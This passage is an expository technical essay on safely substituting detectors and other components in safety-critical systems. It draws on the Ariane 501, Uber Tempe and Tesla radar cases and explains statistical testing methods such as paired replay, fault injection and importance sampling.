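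Nobody will be able to repeat such a comparison after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration and mentions only that Perspective inspired various other tools. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the problem the closure creates for research that used the service as a measuring instrument. A website that wants to compare a replacement with Perspective on its own comments must collect Perspective's scores before the service closes.

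Other companies already advertise replacements. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* promises a "drop-in replacement" with the same toxicity categories, using OpenAI's moderation model. But OpenAI's list has no toxicity category. Perspective defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion. OpenAI's harassment category covers harassing language towards a target, so a rude remark about a film might be toxic without counting as harassment. Even where category names match, there is no reason to expect a score of 0.8 to mean the same thing in both services.

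The discussion *Discourse Google Perspective API* instead recommends that users of the forum software Discourse switch to a general-purpose language model. Such a model has no built-in toxicity score, so someone would have to design one or write new moderation rules.

### Keeping the false-alarm rate constant

A provider can also take responsibility for keeping its customers' thresholds valid. In a 2026 blog post about its own security products, Cisco describes how it does this for its attack detectors, which it retrains often. If a customer accepts false alarms on 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, a retrained detector should not change that rate to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000 without the customer knowing.

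Cisco runs each new detector on harmless requests and fits a function that converts its raw scores to a fixed scale of false-alarm rates. A converted score of 0.50 then corresponds to the same rate in every version, so the customer can leave the threshold alone. The method needs no examples of attacks, which is convenient because attacks are rare and attackers change their tactics when detectors improve.

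It does need a lot of harmless data. If the false-alarm rate is $p$, a sample of $n$ harmless requests should produce about $np$ false alarms, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$. At 95% confidence, the relative error is then roughly

$$\pm\frac{2}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

To keep this within 50%, $np$ must be at least 16, so the smallest $n$ is $16/p$, which is Cisco's rule of thumb. A rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 16,000 harmless requests, and 1 in 10,000 requires 160,000.

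The method holds the false alarm rate constant, but not the number of misses. If an engineer applied it to a new pedestrian detector that was worse at distinguishing people from shadows, the vehicle would brake for shadows as rarely as before but overlook more people. The false alarms may also affect different requests. A customer's invoicing program that never triggered the old detector could trigger the new one every day, even if the overall rate was still 1 in 1,000.

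As evidence, Cisco reports a test on a public collection of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. It concludes that the conversion is very accurate as long as harmless traffic stays fairly constant. Cisco is a vendor describing its own method, and it gives no figures on how often earlier updates disrupted customers' work.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch on 4 June 1996. It contained no learned model, but the inquiry documented how a stand-in used only in testing can leave a fault undiscovered.

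According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement so that the main computer can steer. Ariane 5's engineers had reused the unit and its software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. One software function aligned the sensors before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This had allowed a quick restart after an interrupted countdown on Ariane 4. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

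The function converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value could not get that high on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the conversion failed. The unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error.

The backup unit had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier, because it had identical hardware and software and measured the same motion. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist, and the air pressure tore the rocket apart.

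Before the launch, engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the flight with much of the real equipment connected, but they replaced the two inertial units with specially written software modules. They used the real unit only in some open-loop tests, which apparently checked its electrical connections and basic communication with the main computer. These tests covered the interface but not the unit's behaviour in flight.

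The original plan was to include the real units and feed them simulated sensor signals. The project dropped this plan in 1992 for four reasons:

- The units counted as fully tested on their own.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate failures with a model of the unit but not with real equipment.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made it harder to connect them.

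The Inquiry Board considered these arguments technically valid. It accepted simulated replacements in principle, provided someone first checks that earlier tests covered everything the replacement leaves out. But nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. The stand-in could reproduce only what its programmers knew about the unit, and they did not know about this fault.

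The Board concluded that a ground test of the unit alone, with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation, "would have" exposed the fault. It was less certain about the full simulation, writing that including the real unit "could have" exposed the fault. This caution is reasonable because the simulation would have needed sufficiently realistic signals. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual flight path.

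The engineers had justified the stand-in by assuming that the unit's own tests were complete, so the same gap affected both levels of testing. This weakens the argument that the stand-in was not to blame because a proper test of the unit alone would have been enough. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's response to the inquiry, commits the agency to deliberately overlapping successive tests, using real equipment in system tests wherever possible, and simulating real flight paths on the unit's electronics.

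### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

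The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and started again.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
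| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

After most changes of class, the software treated the woman as stationary, because a single position contains no information about movement. When the class stayed the same for a moment, it assumed she would follow the lane as a vehicle or bicycle would. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

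Uber had not replaced its detector, but the crash showed that the system's predictions were useful only if an object's class stayed the same from one moment to the next. An interface specification would not normally include that requirement. Throughout the seconds before impact, the detector reported an object with a permitted class, and the system recorded no sensor or software failure. A new detector could classify single images more accurately but still make the predictions worse by changing an object's class more often.

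Simulation with a ground-truth stand-in would probably have missed this problem. The stand-in would have labelled the woman a pedestrian every time, so the software would have kept her earlier positions. The NTSB notes that the software could use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It also added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version, the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and the car braked in time. Uber had made several changes by then, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

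The investigation also documented a substitution in service. Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not decide between conflicting commands. Uber's software had its own emergency function, which worked differently:

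- It waited one second before braking hard, because Uber was concerned about false alarms.
- If the situation was still dangerous, it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision completely.
- Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

Volvo's system would have braked even if it could only reduce the speed of the impact. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety by switching that system off without replacing all its capabilities.

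The one-second wait probably had less effect on the impact speed than the late recognition did. Uber's software also let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation suggests that if the software had started braking as soon as it recognised the danger, the car would have hit the woman at about 56 km/h instead of 63.

Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations in the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they could be too favourable for the same reason as tests that use true positions. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the encounter on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

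The class changes were not the sole cause of the death. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the inattention of the operator, who was looking at her phone instead of the road. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators.

Investigators could reconstruct the class changes because Uber had recorded them in detail and a death had prompted an investigation. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. If class changes delayed the software on any of those trips but the operator braked in time to prevent an accident, the public record would not show the problem.

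### Tesla's removal of radar

In May 2021, after announcing the change, Tesla began building Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America without radar. Driver-assistance features that had used both radar and cameras now relied on cameras and neural networks. This is the reverse of a deterministic stand-in, because a learned component took over work from a simpler sensor. Electrek's *Tesla vehicles without radar still have Autopilot safety features* (2021) emphasised that the new cars still had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which kept their names.

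Tesla did not treat the new perception as fully equivalent at first. According to its announcement, quoted by Electrek, it limited automatic steering to 75 mph (121 km/h) and increased the minimum following distance. It also warned that Smart Summon, which drives a parked car to its owner, and emergency lane keeping might be temporarily unavailable. The longer following distance is an example of adapting downstream rules to a new component. When the Model S and Model X lost their radar in February 2022, the steering limit was 80 mph (129 km/h), according to Motor Authority.

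Engadget's *NHTSA pulls driver assist designations for 'Tesla Vision' cars* reported that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had withdrawn its driver-assistance designations for Tesla cars without radar. In a statement quoted by Teslarati, Tesla said that neither NHTSA nor the insurers' testing institute IIHS had yet rated certain features on the new cars, and that it expected tests within weeks to restore the ratings. NHTSA had declined to apply results from cars with radar to cars without it, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the cameras performed worse.

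Complaints about unexpected braking can give a regulator good reason to investigate, but they could not settle the question either, because a comparison would require the number of complaints and the distance driven for cars with and without radar. Publicity about the change could also lead more owners to complain. Cars already on the road offer a better comparison. According to a Tesla service bulletin, also quoted by Teslarati, their features that used the front radar had moved to cameras too. With Tesla's driving data, someone could compare how often the same cars braked without reason before and after the switch, allowing for other software updates in the same period.

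## Tests that exercise the safety logic with the new component

Engineers could compare the same Tesla cars before and after an update only once the update was on the road. They can make a similar comparison earlier by running the safety logic on the new component's output. The tests range from a check that takes milliseconds to weeks of simulation, and each can miss some of the silent changes.

### Interface checks and inherited tests

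Type and range checks cover only the component's output. In the running example, they would confirm that every score is a number between 0 and 1 and that every box lies inside the image. They would catch NaN and a component that reports percentages, whose score of 85 would exceed every threshold. A constant score of 0.88 would pass, and so would an empty list. A timing check is also worth adding, because it would reveal that a faster component sends twenty lists a second to a three-frame counter designed for ten.

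Following Liskov and Wing's rules, the next step is to run the old detector's tests on the new component. A typical test takes a recorded image of a pedestrian at 20 metres and requires a score of at least 0.5. Programmers set the threshold low so that the test doesn't fail after every retraining. A stub that always returns an empty list fails, but a compressed network that gives the pedestrian 0.6 passes, even if the old detector gave 0.95 and the vehicle now slows down where it used to brake. These tests don't work on a ground-truth stand-in, because it doesn't process images.

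The safety logic usually has its own tests, and many of them replace the detector with a test double, which is the general name for a stand-in in an automated test. A stub returns fixed answers, a fake is a simplified working version, and a mock also checks how the program calls it. By these definitions, a ground-truth stand-in is a kind of fake.

Coding agents, which are programs that write code on their own, now produce some of these tests. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.25 million changes made in 2025 to 2,168 software projects. They use "mock" for every kind of test double. Agents added mocks in 36% of their test changes, compared with 26% of all other test changes. Part of this gap probably reflects which projects use agents. Within projects with at least 50 changes by agents, the typical shares were 36% and 28%, a difference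 they classify as small. Within projects with fewer agent changes, the typical shares were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference.

The study counts mocks but doesn't measure how many bugs they hide. Its warning still applies to a detector. A test with a mock is informative only if the mock behaves like the real component, and the two can drift apart as the real one changes. Hora and Robbes recommend putting rules about mocks into the instruction files that agents read. For the example vehicle, one such rule could require at least some tests of the fallback to use recorded detector output.

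### Branch coverage

Branch coverage records which parts of a program run during a test. Suppose the old detector triggers the example's fallback in 420 of 1,000 recorded scenes. A stand-in that outputs only 0 or 1 triggers it in none of them, so the coverage report lists zero runs for that branch.

An ordinary coverage report may not show this. If a test double returns 0.5, the fallback runs and the report shows 100% coverage, even though the new component can never produce that score. Engineers therefore have to measure coverage with the new component supplying the scores. They also need the old component's figures for the same recordings, because zero coverage of the fallback could mean that the recordings contain no doubtful objects.

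Coverage doesn't measure whether a branch ran at the right time. If the stand-in gives a score of 0.5 to a single shrub and 0 to every half-hidden pedestrian, the fallback counts as covered even though it never ran for the pedestrians. Comparing how often each branch runs is better than checking whether it ran at all, but it still doesn't show which objects triggered the branch.

### Score distributions

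Many silent changes begin with the scores, so engineers can compare the two components' scores on the same recordings. This takes little work because nobody has to label the images first. Engineers should compare the scores separately for each class and distance, as these made-up figures illustrate.

| Objects | Share scoring at least 0.9, old component | New component |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cars | 80% | 83% |
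| 100 pedestrians | 70% | 43% |
| All 1,000 | 79% | 79% |

The total is the same, but the vehicle would brake for far fewer pedestrians. The comparison must also include the number of reported objects, because a component that misses all the difficult pedestrians could have a higher average score than before.

The decisions could differ even if every row matched perfectly. Two components can each give scores of 0.9 or more to 70% of pedestrians, but to different pedestrians. They can also spread the low scores differently over time, which affects a rule that depends on three consecutive frames.

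### Paired replay

Paired replay passes both components' output for the same recordings through the safety logic and compares the decisions. For example, in 1,000 scenes where the vehicle should brake for a pedestrian, both components might lead to the same decision in 970. The vehicle might brake only with the old component in 22 scenes (new misses) and only with the new one in 8 (new catches).

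If the components were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=22}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.016.$$

This is the exact version of McNemar's test, also called a sign test. It ignores the 970 agreements because they don't show which component is better. The difference in the miss rate is $(22-8)/1000$, or 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.5. The test can work with very few cases. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method corrects 8 of 20 answers and spoils 1, and the same formula gives $p = 0.04$. But with fewer than six disagreements, $p$ can't fall below 0.05 even if they all favor the same component.

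Keeping only the totals would give much weaker evidence. Suppose the old component missed 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians and the new one missed 114. A test that treats these as two independent samples gives a $p$ of about 0.31, so the change would look like chance.

The same loss of information makes unpaired tests expensive to plan. To tell a miss rate of 1% from one of 2%, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each component needs

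$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times0.99+0.02\times0.98)}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

scenes, or 4,600 in total. For paired tests, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for the smallest difference $\delta$ that a test with $m$ cases will reliably detect. If $\rho$ is the share of cases in which exactly one of the two components is right, then at the same error rates

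$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\rho/m}.$$

If the new component misses every pedestrian that the old one missed and an equal number of others, $\rho$ is 1% and about 785 scenes are enough. If the two components never miss the same pedestrian, $\rho$ is 3% and the test needs about 2,350 scenes. Pairing therefore reduces the number of scenes needed most for a compressed network, which tends to repeat the original's mistakes, and least for a hand-written rule.

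Zhuang and colleagues developed the formula for language models with 4-bit weights. They recommend choosing $\delta$, $m$ and an assumed $\rho$ before the test, and publishing both counts of disagreements. In their own pilot study, they had kept only the totals and not the individual results, so they could not run the paired test or check their assumption about $\rho$.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran paired tests on language models, using about 25,000 tasks. Storing one model's intermediate results in 8 bits lowered its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points ($p \approx 0.00002$) and switched 9.0% of its answers between right and wrong. Another 8-bit version switched 8.7% without any loss of accuracy, so the number of changed decisions alone doesn't show that a component is worse. Even rerunning the original model with the same command switched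 1.3%. Before comparing two detectors, an engineer should therefore replay the old one twice to measure how often its output changes between runs.

Kübler and colleagues also claim that their method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points, but the evidence for this is weaker. They used three tests and counted a drop as real if any of them gave a $p$ below 0.05. For this model, the three values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076.

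They save computation by leaving out cases that are unlikely to change. For one collection of questions, they ran the original model ten times with a little randomness and dropped every question whose result never varied. This nearly halved the collection but kept 86–89% of the answers that changed after compression. For a compressed detector, an engineer could favour scenes whose old scores lie near a threshold. This would be a mistake with a hand-written rule, which may miss pedestrians that the old model detected easily.

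A larger sample doesn't remove all of replay's limits. Fifteen new misses and fifteen new catches give a $p$ of 1 even if the misses are children and the catches are parked vans, so someone has to review the scenes. Consecutive frames are similar, so each encounter should count once, not once per frame. The recorded vehicle also follows its original course whatever the new component reports.

### Tests without a single failure

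If the new component causes no missed braking in 1,000 independent scenes, its true failure rate may still be above zero. A rate $p$ would produce this result with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. In general, $n$ tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one failure per million scenes, an engineer would need about three million scenes without a failure.

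### Fault injection

Recordings contain only the errors that a component happened to make. In fault injection, engineers add errors on purpose between the component and the safety logic. For the example vehicle, they could delete a pedestrian for five frames just as the vehicle approaches, or set the score to 0.5 to force a call to the fallback. This shows which errors the safety logic can tolerate, but not whether the new component makes them, so engineers still need replay to choose realistic errors.

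*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* reports 18,356 simulated runs in which a car had to cross a junction through gaps between five other vehicles. Roughly 1% of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision. With injected errors, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high on average.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without injection |
|---|---|
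| A vehicle goes missing | 5.20 |
| A region of the view is blind | 4.92 |
| All positions are rotated | 2.52 |
| A vehicle appears that doesn't exist | 2.23 |
| The data arrive late | 1.81 |
| All distances are too long or too short | 1.46 (not significant) |

The effects of individual errors varied widely around these averages. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating all positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but rotating them to the left had no significant effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic. When the missing or invented vehicle was the third in line, there were fewer collisions than with no injected error. An engineer who tested only one error in one place could easily conclude, wrongly, that the safety logic was robust.

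Error frequency also mattered. The odds did not change significantly at injection probabilities of 1% and 5%, but they were 8.5 times as high at 50%. These results come from a single junction and a simple controller, so the errors in the table could rank differently at another junction or with another controller.

The study also reports that the average smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. Injected errors can't explain this drop. In half of the conditions, the simulator decided once per run whether to inject an error, with probabilities that averaged 18%, so about four in five of those runs contained no error. The average distance across all runs in those conditions was 1.73 metres shorter than the baseline. If the errors alone had caused this, the distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the entire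 baseline distance. Something else must have differed between the baseline and the other runs. The finding that collisions rose with the injection probability is more trustworthy, because it also appears among the runs with the injection software switched on.

### Sampling rare failures

Some failures are so rare that ordinary simulation never produces them. Importance sampling makes the errors more frequent and then corrects for this. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, independently, and three particular misses in a row cause a crash. The probability of a crash is one in a million. If the simulator raises the miss rate to 50%, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash then counts as

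$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.5}\right)^3 = 0.000008$$

instead of 1, and multiplying this by 1/8 gives one in a million again.

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) applied the idea to a car that follows another at 70 km/h and has to brake when the car ahead stops. A perception error model imitated a camera-based detector. In 10,000 ordinary simulations, the following car never crashed.

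With a constant miss rate of 50%, the car crashed in 77 of 100 runs, but the estimated crash probability was about $10^{-48}$, far too low. Most of these runs included many harmless misses, which made them so unlikely at the real miss rate that they added almost nothing to the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore trained a small network, over ten rounds of 100 runs, to choose the distances at which to raise the miss rate. The network left the rate almost unchanged at safe distances and raised it where a miss would lead to a crash. The car then crashed in 52 of 100 runs, and the estimate was $5\times10^{-15}$.

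That number depends heavily on the error model, which calculates the probability of each miss from the scene alone, regardless of whether the detector missed the car a moment earlier. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that misses 1% of images and must miss 20 in a row to cause a crash. If the misses are independent, the probability is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$. If 80% of misses are followed by another miss, it is $0.01\times0.8^{19}$, or about 1 in 7,000. The method is therefore more useful for producing crashes that engineers can study than for predicting an accident rate. It also leaves out false detections and assumes that the error model's probabilities are well calibrated.

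### Shadow runs and the closed loop

In a shadow run, the new component processes live sensor data in a vehicle that the old one still controls. This reveals delays on the vehicle's computer and covers situations that nobody thought to record. A shadow run can't show the consequences of a changed decision. If the old component triggers braking at 25 metres and the new one would have waited until 22, the images from those three metres come from a vehicle that is already slowing. Testing those consequences requires a closed loop, usually in a simulator, where the new component's output affects how the vehicle moves and what its sensors record next.

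NVIDIA's closed-loop test of its Halos system scores the safety decision itself. Halos watches a warehouse with cameras and decides whether to mute an alarm or let it sound when people are near a forklift. NVIDIA's *Overview* of the test tool argues that no single perception result can prove that the final response was right and on time. The tool therefore uses the simulator's true positions to work out what the decision should have been, and compares this with the actual decision. The perception software still has to find people and forklifts in the simulated camera images, because the true positions are used only for grading and not to replace the detector, as they would be in a ground-truth stand-in.

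According to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page, the tool records both decisions 30 times a second and cuts the recording into clips of about 40 seconds, each between two times the forklift crosses a trailer's entrance. A clip passes if the decisions agree in at least 95% of its frames. A 40-second clip has 1,200 frames, so it can pass with 60 wrong ones, which is two seconds of video. A clip can therefore still pass if a person is in danger for two seconds and the alarm stays muted the whole time.

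For this reason, NVIDIA's *Interpreting the Report* also lists the share of frames in which the alarm was correctly active, and calls this the safety-critical direction. In the two-second example, that share would be 0%. The tool prints "n/a" if a scenario never tests one of the two decisions, roughly as a coverage report marks branches that never ran. The guide advises caution with percentages based on fewer than 500 frames.

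A separate part of the tool measures perception quality, and it could overrate a poor replacement. It doesn't count misses in areas the cameras can't see, and it infers those areas from where detections occurred. If a new detector never finds a forklift deep inside a trailer, the tool may treat that area as out of view. NVIDIA recommends checking the raw figures for this area. The score for the safety decision doesn't have this problem because it is calculated from the true positions.

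The tool also restarts the safety software before each scenario, because a known fault makes one of the software's counters drift during long runs. The restarts keep one scenario from affecting the next, but a series of short tests can't show how the software behaves after a whole shift. NVIDIA's *Regression Testing Reporter (Preview)* labels the tool a preview, and NVIDIA describes the tool's pass marks as guidance for reading a run, not as acceptance criteria.

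No single test covers all seven silent changes. The table lists the cheapest one that is likely to reveal each.

| Silent change | Test | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted thresholds | Score distributions | Separate figures by class and distance |
| Branches that never run | Branch coverage | Scores from the new component, not from a test double |
| Distorted accumulated evidence | Paired replay | Whole sequences of frames |
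| More misses in a row | Paired replay | Whole sequences of frames |
| Dependent channels | Paired replay of both channels | A count of objects that both miss |
| Hidden delay | Timing check, then closed loop | The computer that the vehicle will use |
| Outdated conformal cut-off | Count of real objects outside the predicted sets | New labelled data |

### Safety standards

Formal rules address such a replacement only in general terms. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles that use AI, covers risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and hardware faults in AI components (ISO, 2024). Manufacturers that apply it follow a safety life cycle and build an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough. The testing company UL says the specification also covers measures after deployment. The British standards body BSI (2025) has published a worked example for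 a learned object detector. If a manufacturer replaced such a detector, evidence about the old one would presumably no longer support the argument, and the manufacturer would have to revise the affected parts. But the specification concentrates on machine learning, so a manufacturer that replaced a detector with a hand-written rule, which contains no machine learning, might have to rely mainly on other standards.

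### A procedure for substitution

For a component that will go into service, the tests fit into the following order:

1. **Record what the safety logic uses.** List every threshold, counter, weight and time limit that depends on the old component, and the property behind it. The example's list would include "three frames at ten per second, to filter out reflections".
2. **Recalibrate the scores** on labelled data that played no part in building the component. For a rule with only two outcomes, this step may show that the interface needs a different signal.
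3. **Choose the thresholds again** on further data, with a stated target such as "no more missed pedestrians than before".
4. **Freeze everything**, including the code around the component. Any later change to the scores sends the engineer back to step 2.
5. **Replay both components** on recordings that nobody used in the earlier steps. Decide beforehand how large a difference matters, and inspect every disagreement.
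6. **Run the closed loop** with realistic delays, and inject the errors that replay revealed.
7. **Label every result obtained with a stand-in.** "No collisions in 1,000 runs" should become "no collisions in 1,000 runs with true positions and all scores at 1.0".

Steps 2, 3 and 5 need separate data, because a threshold tends to look good on the scenes used to choose it.

The third step is different when the stand-in is for testing. The thresholds must stay as they are because the real detector will return. The engineer should instead adjust the stand-in's scores and errors until it triggers the same decisions as the detector. Changing the thresholds to suit the stand-in would make the simulation run smoothly but leave the vehicle with the wrong settings.

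Replaying a thousand five-second scenes, or 50,000 images, takes about 16 minutes at the 19 milliseconds per image that Pham and Ho measured on a small onboard computer. To compare the two components, someone needs to label only the scenes in which the decisions differ, 30 in the worked example. Recalibration needs more labelling, particularly for rare groups such as pedestrians at dusk.

The closed-loop tests take the most time. Detecting that a failure rate has halved from 1% takes about 4,700 runs of each version, as calculated earlier. At 200 steps per run and the 1.64 seconds per step that Sadeghi and colleagues measured with their detector, testing one version would take a laptop almost 18 days. Using true positions instead of the detector, it would take less than six hours.

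The stand-in was supposed to save these 18 days, but it can still save time in testing, largely because the tests run at different frequencies. The comparison with the detector is necessary once per detector version, while the simulation takes little compute and may run after every change to the planner. Some uses need hardly any comparison. If a constant stub is used only to check that the program starts and that messages arrive, the interface checks and an accurate label are enough.

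The saving recurs in every vehicle in service, so a single long test is easier to justify. The objection is strongest for a manufacturer that retrains its compressed detector every month, because the full procedure would then occupy a single machine for more than half the month. Such a manufacturer could run the replay for every version and run the full closed loop only for versions whose replay shows more disagreements than a preset limit. A fault that appears only in the closed loop, such as a delay, could then reach the road in versions that skipped that test.
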